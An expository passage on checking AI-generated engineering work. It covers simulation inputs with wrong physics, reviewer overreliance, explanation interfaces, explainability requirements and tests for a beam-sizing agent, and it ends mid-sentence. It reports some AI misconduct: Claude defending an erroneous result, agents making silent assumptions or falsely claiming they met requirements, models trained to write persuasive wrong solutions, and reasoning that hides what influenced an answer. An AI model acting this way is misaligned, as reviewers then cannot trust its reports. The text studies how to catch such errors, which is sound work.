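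Software can correctly solve a different problem from the one the engineer posed. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models write input files for 220 simulation tasks in MOOSE, an open-source finite element program, and repair them using MOOSE's error messages. After the repairs, between 74% and 83% of the files ran, but 39% to 40% of all the files ran with the wrong physics, such as a missing term in an equation or a wrong boundary condition.

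The researchers counted a file as running if the solver started without an earlier error, so some of these simulations might have failed later. They judged the physics by reconstructing the equations from each file and comparing them with the intended ones. When they gave the language models a similar comparison as feedback, the share of files that ran with the wrong physics fell to between 28 and 31%. But the feedback compared each file with the language model's own interpretation of the request, so a file could match it and still be wrong if the model had misinterpreted the request.

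Taverniers and colleagues found the same problem while developing their system. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitor the site until day 3,650. The language model wrote files that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop the injection after day 1,460. Their conservation check passed because it compared the amount stored with the amount injected in the simulation. Injecting 5 kg per second for all 3,650 days would total about 1.6 million tonnes instead of the requested 0.25 million. The researchers added checks that compare the injection rate and dates with the request.

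A wrong input can also go unnoticed through many rounds of work. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE used language models to simulate a reactor for growing graphene. GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The error lasted for 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed. A hand calculation would have exposed it. At the reactor's pressure and inlet temperature, about 1,750 cm³ of gas enters per second through a tube with a cross-section of 5.07 cm², which gives a velocity of 3.45 m/s.

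Asking Claude to check its own work did not help in another part of the project, where a simulation showed graphene covering the surface about 200 times too fast. Claude defended the result with increasingly detailed physical arguments. The researchers found the errors by comparing the code with published equations term by term. The study followed one beginner working on one problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

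The choice of method is harder to check, because an unsuitable method can give a wrong answer even when the inputs and code are correct. Jeon and colleagues built a system that estimates how likely a structural component is to fail. A language model chooses the type of method, and a separate program computes the probability. The researchers warn that a poor choice can produce a "numerically valid but inaccurate" estimate.

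Suppose the wind load on a mast follows a normal distribution with an average of zero, and the mast fails if the load exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. A first-order reliability method finds one of the nearest points of failure and treats the failure boundary there as flat, so it gives a failure probability of 0.135%. The true value is 0.27%, because failure on the other side is equally likely. Re-running the code will give 0.135% every time. Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random loads and counts the failures, would include failures on both sides, about 27 in 10,000 draws.

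Users of this system can confirm or correct key decisions along the way. But it is meant for engineers without advanced training in reliability theory, who may find it hard to judge the choice of method.

### What an execution log leaves out

An execution log accurately records which calculations ran, but not why they ran. If the log for the beam contains deflection calculations for only the IPE 270 and the IPE 330, the engineer can see that no calculation tested the IPE 300, but can't tell from the log whether their remark about the IPE 330 caused this gap.

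The engineer can fill the gap by running the calculation for the missing size. The optimiser in the robot study searches the whole catalogue, so nobody has to ask why it ignored a particular motor, but engineers can still question the choice of constraints. They can see from a log that GPT-5.5 wrote a formula for battery endurance and none for, say, vibration, but not whether it had a reason to leave vibration out.

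Logs can also omit where some inputs came from. The system that Taverniers and colleagues built keeps a list of assumptions. When its fixed code fills in a value that the request left open, the list records the value and the reason. The list leaves out values that the language model wrote, and nothing in the input file identifies their origin. An engineer who finds a rock permeability in the file can't tell whether it came from the request, from an example or from the language model alone.

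To show why this matters, the researchers gave the sealing layer above the storage rock the same permeability as the storage rock. The value was physically possible, and the simulation finished and passed its physics checks. Finding the error required comparing each layer with the request.

One remedy is to mark every input as an assumption unless it has a source, such as a drawing number or a page in a data sheet. The language model may get a source wrong, but the engineer can check the input against the document instead of having to judge the model's reasons.

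When the system has to choose a method, it can run two and report both results. For the mast, one method gives 0.135% and the other about 0.27%, so an engineer who saw both would know that something needs explaining, whatever led the model to choose the first-order method. This takes more computing time and works only if someone knows of a suitable alternative. Nobody can list all the options for a floor layout, so an engineer may have to sketch a second layout before looking at the one the system recommends.

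## How well people review AI reasoning

Saved scripts and source references let an engineer check a recommendation, but an engineer who doesn't use them may still approve a mistake that they could have found. The aerospace study could not test for this because the agent made no errors for its two engineers to catch. To measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, researchers need to give them some recommendations that are known to be wrong.

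### Overreliance and underreliance

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is rejecting a right one. Each has its own rate:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI doesn't measure how well they tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a system sizes 100 beams and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Reviewers A and B each accept 80 of them, so their agreement rates are the same even if A caught every error and B caught none. Reviewer C accepts all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, and has the highest agreement rate.

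| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sizes accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong sizes accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Overreliance | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 68% | 80% |

Reviewers A and B agree with the system equally often, but A finds most of the errors, while B accepts four out of five beams whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The share of correct decisions can also mislead. Reviewer C catches no errors and still scores higher than B, because most of the recommendations were right.

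The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Rejecting a good beam size may waste an hour, while accepting a bad one may leave a building with a sagging floor.

### The cost of checking

Early experiments had mixed results on whether explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that when people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

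The second result supports the argument that an explanation helps only if it lowers the cost of verification. A simple version assumes that a reviewer checks a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose an engineer believes that 2% of beam recommendations are wrong, that a check finds 90% of errors, and that a missed error leads to ten hours of rework. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 10 hours, or about 11 minutes, so the engineer will skip a check that takes 20 minutes but do one that takes five. Listing the deflection of every beam size might shorten the check from 20 minutes to five.

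But an explanation can also persuade the engineer without making the answer easier to check, which lowers p and leaves c unchanged. If fluent reasoning convinces the engineer that only 0.5% of the recommendations are wrong, the check is worth less than three minutes, and the engineer skips even the short one. This could explain both early results.

An engineer in responsible charge is not allowed to skip a check just because this sum is negative. But under a deadline, people probably act as if a similar calculation applied.

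### When the error is on the page

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better layout helps people find errors. They gave each of 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind. One group read the solutions as ordinary text. The others saw the same steps in one of three interactive formats: one step at a time with colour-coded numbers, as lines of simple code with the current values alongside, or as a diagram.

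| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People did significantly better on verdicts and on finding the faulty step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. According to the paper's abstract, they were also faster with the interactive formats, but no difference in time between any two formats was significant.

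The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would score 90%, which is higher than any group's average. The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing because the step is harder to guess. The study provides little evidence about underreliance, since each student saw only one correct solution.

It also tests only part of the verification-cost argument. The students were told to judge every solution, so they did not have to decide whether checking was worth the trouble. In terms of the formula, the interactive formats raised d, the chance that a check finds the error, but an engineer with 40 other recommendations to approve might not check at all.

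### When something is missing

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one picture each of a social situation, along with an AI model's moral judgement and its reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in most of the chains of reasoning, and they asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

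| Planted error | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A premise or step left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Even in clean reasoning, 15.5% of workers reported an error, so the detection rate for omissions is only about 24 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Omissions also barely lowered people's agreement with the judgement, from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale. Language models given the same task had trouble with omissions too. When the researchers examined the reasoning of six models without planting any errors, omissions were the most common error.

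Confident wording such as "clearly" and "without doubt" reduced the odds that a worker would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It did not change how much workers said they trusted the system, so asking them about their trust would not have revealed the effect.

Engineers would probably catch more contradictions than these workers did, because they can check engineering reasoning by calculation, which is not possible with moral judgements. There is less reason to expect engineers to do better on omissions such as the missing IPE 300, which recalculating the written figures would not reveal.

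Omissions also caused trouble on a more practical task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

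The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

### Faster checks that catch no more errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising an agent's finished job: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list.

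Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's procedure seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". They had judged whether the steps were plausible, not whether the agent had carried them out properly. The flowchart made this easy because it showed the plan and left out the details that contained the errors.

Participants caught the most errors with the list, but they were also slowest with it, averaging 542 seconds on a wrong answer, compared with 427 with the flowchart and 294 with the linked text. This doesn't fit the idea that people catch more errors when checking takes less time. However, each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

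A third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the agent's original display and four with a new interface, which linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot and text. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. The paper does not report overreliance and underreliance separately, but readers can reconstruct the counts from its averages.

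| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers. Overreliance stayed at 46%. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster, and those who missed one felt more confident.

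These results are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The interface's design may explain why reviewers using it caught no more errors. The researchers prepared its contents by hand, based on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Reviewers could therefore find the agent's claims more quickly, but the claims were no easier to test.

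Making AI reasoning easier to check is useful only if the easier check could expose the actual error. In the beam example, the line "lightest size that passes" with a tick beside it takes a second to read, but it would look the same if the system had skipped the IPE 300. A table of every IPE size with its deflection, calculated by a script, takes a little longer to read but makes the error obvious.

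### Review in a company that doubled its output

Experiments usually give people a few items to check and enough time to check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where reviewers had many items to check and little time. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is added to the shared code.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

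By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

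Careful review was more stable in absolute terms than these percentages suggest. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of the additional pull requests received either approval without comment or no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

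After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. The company's reviewers seem to have been willing to examine AI-written code but short of attention to give it.

It is unclear whether this let more errors through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though that share leaves out mistakes nobody has noticed. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

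The data also cannot measure overreliance, because nobody knows which of the approved changes were wrong. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or no reading at all. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written. A stronger test would randomly assign changes to full or light review and then track the defects in each group.

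### What software engineers say they want

For *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked 860 Microsoft developers in 2025 where they did and did not want AI in their work. They turned the answers into 35 guidelines, several of which directly concern review. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer rated the guidelines for the kinds of work they do.

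| What the developers would demand of AI | Want to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Back claims with evidence, and state assumptions, reasoning and uncertainty | 99% |
| Link explanations and recommendations to their sources | 98% |
| Hold consequential changes until a person signs off | 94% |
| Deliver work in self-contained pieces that a person can review | 92% |
| Never certify the quality of its own output | 83% |

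The percentages leave out people who answered "unsure". Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. Choudhuri and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may endorse a practice they would not keep up.

The larger limitation is that the survey measures what people want, not what helps them catch errors. Nearly everyone would like a link to the source, but the survey doesn't show how many would open it. In the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but accepted the result anyway, saying "I'm just gonna trust it". People can also like an interface that doesn't help them catch more errors. Participants in the last of those studies appreciated the new interface, although they caught exactly as many errors without it.

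Human sign-off has a similar weakness, as in the software company's silent approvals. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns that review can become nominal, with checkpoints too rushed to give anyone real control.

Other surveys describe changes in reviewing that they cannot measure. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes (6.1 on average) than for human-written ones (about 5.3). A ranking can't show whether respondents spend more or less time on review overall. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the burden that AI-written code places on later reviewers, but it inferred this burden from survey responses and did not measure hours or defects.

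Small studies of what developers do are less encouraging than the surveys of what they want. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of AI as spot-checking. It also cites an observational study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

None of the controlled experiments above involved engineers reviewing a design or programmers reviewing code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for experiments and field studies on how AI-written code affects reviewers' fatigue and automation bias. Until such results exist, an engineering organisation that wants to know how many errors its reviewers catch will have to measure that itself.

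### Training models to write checkable reasoning

One way to reduce the work of checking is to train the model to write reasoning that is easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school maths problems by rewarding a language model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could verify. They also trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the smaller one would learn to detect them.

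As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging solutions from the helpful version and less accurate at judging those from the deceptive version. Text that is easy for a small model to check can therefore be easier for people to check too, but training can also make wrong reasoning more persuasive.

The training by Hase and Potts also uses a second language model as a reader, but it rewards reasoning that reveals what influenced the answer. Such reasoning can still be tedious to check. Neither experiment used engineering designs, where much of the reviewer's work is comparing the text with drawings and data sheets. Clearer writing would make that comparison easier only if it included the source of each value.

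### Showing only the key assumptions

Another approach is to leave the reasoning unchanged and show the reviewer only the parts that matter. Treude and Kula (2025), in *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models*, propose an interface that summarises a chain of thought, extracts its assumptions and lets a developer challenge them. In their example, a developer asks for a function that produces a PDF report, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recommends the PyFPDF library. One sentence in the chain of thought shows that the choice rested on the assumption that the report would be simple. A developer who needs complex layouts would want to see that sentence and could ignore most of the rest.

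Treude and Kula present a vision and a list of research questions, but no measurements of reviewers. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested an interface that listed the agent's assumptions. Participants liked the lists, and two people in the second study used them to find errors. But in the controlled comparison, people caught no more errors with the new interface.

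A short list of assumptions also implies that nothing else matters. Two participants became suspicious when the interface showed few assumptions or none, but a busier reviewer might be relieved. If the model that sized the beam also selects the key assumptions to show, it may leave out both the IPE 300 and the engineer's remark about the IPE 330.

A fixed checklist like the one for the heat pump circuit avoids part of this problem because a missing assumption leaves a visible blank field, which doesn't happen in a free-form list.

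### Seeding errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in some of the recommendations they receive. Studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Park and colleagues used planted errors, as did *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. The researchers measured overreliance by how much of the misinformation influenced the final answers. Participants who relied less on the chatbot tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking a response.

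Review time alone would not be enough to judge how well someone reviews. Melo proposes measuring how long a developer needs to reach an informed judgement, but notes that a very short time may mean too much trust and a very long one may mean a poor explanation. Seeded errors help distinguish a fast, skilled reviewer from one who isn't reading.

If a design office plants 20 errors in a few hundred beam recommendations and its reviewers catch 14, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 48% to 85%. The office should also count how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors.

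The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewers found 6 real errors along with the 14 planted ones, and they catch both kinds at the same 70% rate, the files had about 6 / 0.7, or 9, real errors, and about 3 are still there.

This estimate is reliable only if reviewers notice the planted errors about as often as the real ones. In the study by Park and colleagues, people noticed about 69% of contradictions but only 39% of omissions. If the office planted contradictions and the real errors were omissions, finding six real errors would imply about 15 in total, with nine still in the files. The office should therefore plant omissions too, for example by removing the IPE 300 from a list of sizes.

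Seeding might also keep reviewers alert. After a long run of correct recommendations, p in the verification-cost formula falls. If one in 50 recommendations is wrong and the office adds two planted errors to every 50, the share of wrong ones rises from 2% to about 6%. Because the reviewers know this, they may read more closely, but none of these studies tested whether they do. Seeding could also make reviewers reject more correct recommendations or resent the exercise.

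Planted errors are hazardous because a missed one could end up in a building. Someone other than the reviewer has to keep a list of them and remove every one before approval.

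## Writing and verifying the requirement

An office that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch still has to decide whether they catch enough. The requirement for the AI system should define what is enough before anyone buys or builds the system. A typical requirement reads: "The system's reasoning shall be logically coherent and reviewable by engineers."

Nobody can verify this sentence as it stands. Suppose two testers apply it to the five lines that recommended an IPE 330 beam. One passes the system, finding that the steps follow and that any structural engineer could check the deflections. The other fails it because the report never mentions the lighter IPE 300. They can't use the sentence to settle their disagreement because it defines neither "coherent" nor "reviewable". It also doesn't specify whether "reasoning" means the chain of thought or the final report, which engineers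 will review it, how long they will have, or whether one bad recommendation in a thousand counts as a failure.

### What to explain, to whom and in which context

Chazette and colleagues' definition of explainability makes some of these gaps visible. As quoted in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), it states that a system is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if an explainer gives A information that enables A to understand X in that context.

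For the beam, the addressee might be the structural engineer who checks the design, and the context might be a 15-minute review with the drawings at hand. The information needed then depends on the aspect. The explainer needs only one calculation to explain why an IPE 330 is stiff enough, but needs the results for every size in the catalogue to explain why the system did not choose a lighter beam.

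One system can explain a recommendation that another system made. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several definitions and separates the explaining system from the system it explains. A short script that prints the deflection for every beam size could therefore explain a language model's choice, at least for the second aspect.

The definition is less useful for testing, because a tester can't observe understanding directly and people can feel that they understand a false explanation. Leue and colleagues say only that an explanation "contributes to" understanding, since explaining often takes several exchanges. That wording is even harder to test, because almost any true sentence about the beam contributes something. They also propose requiring in the definition that the explanation be correct, which addresses false explanations, but a tester still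 needs something to observe, such as whether the engineer finds a planted error.

### A guideline for the wording

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, developed a guideline for writing explainability requirements. They collected 24 candidate properties from the literature and confirmed many of them in interviews with three developers. They dropped three that overlapped with others or did not concern wording, then asked 20 practitioners to rate the rest and pick the five most important. The final guideline has ten properties, each with an instruction for the writer: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. The table applies five of these to the opening sentence.

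| Property | Instruction, in short | The opening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Use short sentences and simple wording | Passes |
| Singularity | Put one aspect in each requirement | Joins coherence and reviewability with "and" |
| Terminological clarity | Use defined terms | Defines neither property |
| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, system behaviour and expected outcome | Mentions engineers but no trigger or outcome |
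| Verifiability | Specify measurable criteria | Has none |

Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the guideline, even though the practitioners ranked it highly, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement describes what people need. For example, a requirement that every report be under two pages could satisfy all ten properties and still make beam recommendations harder to review.

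They also built the guideline into a tool in which GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests changes. Six practitioners took about 23% less time to write requirements with the tool (85 seconds instead of 111), but all six worked by hand first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Eighteen developers compared the results and found no significant difference in quality.

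Two of the tool's requirements were not verifiable even after going through its checks, so a person still has to check the wording. One required a maths app to offer explanations to make its interface "easier to understand", but did not specify which parts were hard to understand or how to tell whether they had improved. The other required error-free quantities in a shopping list, with a suggestion to follow the iOS version.

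### What engineers in regulated industries ask for

Before setting criteria, an organisation needs to know what its engineers lack. Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers with two to more than twenty years of experience in industries such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy. Each interview lasted 90 to 120 minutes. All ten engineers had used AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams, and three had stopped using them.

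Nine of the ten complained that the tools gave no insight into their output, and engineers in every industry described extensive manual checking. On one telecoms project, a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six. In a medical device project, the tool had assumed a default delay before an alert was escalated. An engineer in the energy sector said their team did not show AI-generated diagrams to outsiders because they could not explain them. Several participants linked every element of a diagram to a written requirement by hand, which exposed requirements the tool had ignored.

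The participants blamed these delays on the lack of explanations, but many of their examples were errors in the diagrams themselves. One tool, for example, treated a load balancer in a power grid as if it distributed network traffic. An explanation might have helped the engineers find this error sooner, but they would still have had to check the diagram. The researchers recruited their participants through LinkedIn and did not compare the tools with any that explained their output. The study therefore shows what these ten engineers want, but it does not measure how much time explanations would save.

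They considered automatic source tracing the most important feature, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. One wanted to click on a component and see which requirement it was linked to, a link an engineer can check by reading the requirement. Another wanted to trace a change to the exact sentence in the input that had triggered it. This second kind of tracing has to be faithful, which an engineer can test by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the change disappears. A requirement for "source tracing" should specify which of the two is needed.

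### What existing rules and standards ask for

Copying a testable requirement from a regulation or standard would be convenient. The most likely sources are the EU's AI Act and documents from EASA (the European Union Aviation Safety Agency) and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

| Text | Key words | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" with "appropriate timing" | Published guidance, not binding |
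| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | "technically reliable and operationally understandable" (its stated aim) | Proposal |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | "approaches and methods" for meeting explainability objectives | Published, voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |

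None of these phrases sets a pass mark. Leue and colleagues cite Walke and colleagues, who concluded that the AI Act is too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. The ISO/IEC specification offers a choice of methods, but an organisation that uses it still has to decide how well the chosen method must work.

The concept paper is the most useful of these texts on who needs an explanation. EASA says that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of how inputs lead to outputs and where the model stops being reliable, while pilots and air traffic controllers need information that suits the operation under way. In a design office, the supplier of the beam-sizing system might need the results of hint tests, while the engineer needs a table of deflections. Issue 2 left large language models for later, and EASA says that the paper is not yet definitive guidance.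 In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed third issue, whose scope includes reinforcement learning and rule-based AI.

EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The wording in the table comes from AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The comment period closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

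EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, addresses aircraft design tools more directly than either document. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this rule, a system that sizes beams might not need qualification if separate software recalculates every beam. A system that selects the load cases for an aircraft part probably would, unless an engineer also works them out independently.

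Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment, and in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. A tool that recommends beam or cable sizes in a design office is normally not a safety component, because it helps people design the product but does not operate as part of it. AI that controls protective equipment in a live power grid could well be covered.

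The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The same package clarifies how the AI Act overlaps with product laws such as the Machinery Regulation (National Law Review, *Another Omnibus Package*, 2026). A design office can still adopt Articles 13 and 14 voluntarily, but it would have to add the criteria itself.

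### Twelve requirements from aerospace

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues drew up a more concrete list for the DUCTILE agent at GKN Aerospace, based on earlier research and on texts including EASA's concept paper.

| Requirement | In short |
|---|---|
| R1 Inspectability | Engineers and auditors can open the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files |
| R2 Reproducibility | The team fixes and logs the versions of the model, prompts and tools, along with the inputs |
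| R3 Deterministic execution | Verified tools do the engineering calculations, and the model only plans and writes code |
| R4 Traceability and auditability | Every file links to the step that generated it |
| R5 Data governance | Data flows comply with confidentiality, export and privacy rules |
| R6 Human oversight | Engineers review the plans and sign off on the outputs |
| R7 Robustness | The agent copes with routine changes in formats, units and names |
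| R8 Observability | The logs contain enough detail to diagnose failures |
| R9 Minimal coupling | Tools connect through simple interfaces, and engineers can read and run the generated code |
| R10 Evaluation | The agent passes repeated, independent runs on selected cases |
| R11 Change control | Any change to the model, prompts, tools or design practice triggers a new evaluation |
| R12 Documentation quality | The documentation is structured well enough for an agent to follow |

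An auditor could check several of these with a yes-or-no question, such as whether every file links to a step. Others would not satisfy Obaidi and colleagues' guideline. R12, for example, requires documentation to be "sufficiently structured" but does not specify how to measure that.

The list is strongest on what the record must contain, but it does not require the agent's stated reasons to be coherent or faithful. This omission is partly deliberate, because verified tools produce the results and engineers can inspect them. R6 requires engineers to review the work but not to catch a given share of the errors, so an engineer who approves every output without reading it closely could appear to comply.

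### The requirement in four clauses

The design office in the beam example could replace the opening sentence with these four clauses:

1. **Coherence:** When the agent recommends a beam, the size in the beam schedule shall follow from the inputs, rules and results in the record.
2. **Record:** For every recommendation, the record shall contain the source of each input, the full prompt, the script with its software versions, and the result for every size in the catalogue.
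3. **Reviewer performance:** Structural engineers who have the record and the drawings shall detect at least 80% of wrong recommendations, in no more than 15 minutes each.
4. **Faithfulness:** When a remark in the prompt changes the recommended size, the stated reasoning shall give that remark as a reason in at least 80% of cases.

The numbers here and in the table are examples. An office should set its own according to the harm a wrong recommendation could cause.

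| Clause | Acceptance test | Pass mark | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coherence | For 59 random jobs, a script repeats the arithmetic, and an engineer who can't see the recommended size works out which size follows from the record | All 59 match | That the loads are right and no rule is missing |
| 2. Record | A script looks for blank fields in every record, and an engineer traces the inputs and re-runs the calculation for 29 random jobs | No blank fields, and all 29 jobs check out | That reviewers use the record |
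| 3. Reviewer performance | Reviewers judge 60 wrong and 60 right recommendations in random order | They catch at least 54 wrong ones and reject at most 6 right ones | How carefully they read when errors are rare |
| 4. Faithfulness | The office runs jobs with and without a remark until the remark has changed 60 recommendations | The reasoning gives the remark as a reason in at least 54 | That nothing else influenced the choice |

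Clause 2 contains a list, which goes against the guideline's advice on singularity. The office could write a separate requirement for each item, or have the script report each field separately. The most important item is the result for every size, because it would have shown that the IPE 300 was missing.

The pass mark is 54 out of 60, or 90%, although clause 3 requires only 80%, because a group can score above its true rate by luck. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors on average would score 54 or more only about 3% of the time. If the pass mark were 48, which is exactly 80%, they would pass more than half the time, and so would many slightly weaker groups.

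The office should also look at each engineer's result, because the total can hide a weak reviewer. If six engineers each judge ten of the wrong recommendations, five of them could catch all ten and the sixth only four, and the group would still reach 54. The planted errors should include omissions as well as contradictions. The test takes up to 30 hours of engineers' time in total.

Clause 3 tests the system and the reviewers together, so a failure doesn't show which of them needs to improve. A supplier can reasonably refuse to guarantee how well a customer's staff will perform. The contract could cover clauses 1, 2 and 4 and make the office responsible for clause 3, or both sides could agree on a panel of reviewers.

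Many current models would probably fail clause 4. In Young's hint tests, models acknowledged the influence of a professor's opinion only about half the time. The office could drop the clause for beam sizes if software tests the whole catalogue, but should keep it for judgements that nobody can recalculate, such as whether three boreholes are enough. The test should also include jobs where the remark made no difference, to catch a system that cites every remark.

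None of the four clauses requires the beam to be strong enough. If 50 of 1,000 recommended beams were too weak, reviewers who caught 80% of the weak ones would still approve ten. The office therefore also needs to set a minimum share of recommendations that must be right, and to test the agent on jobs with known answers.

### What repeated passes show

A language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single pass is weak evidence. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues repeat each test k times and require every run to pass. If all k runs pass, they calculate a lower bound for the true probability of passing, at 95% confidence:

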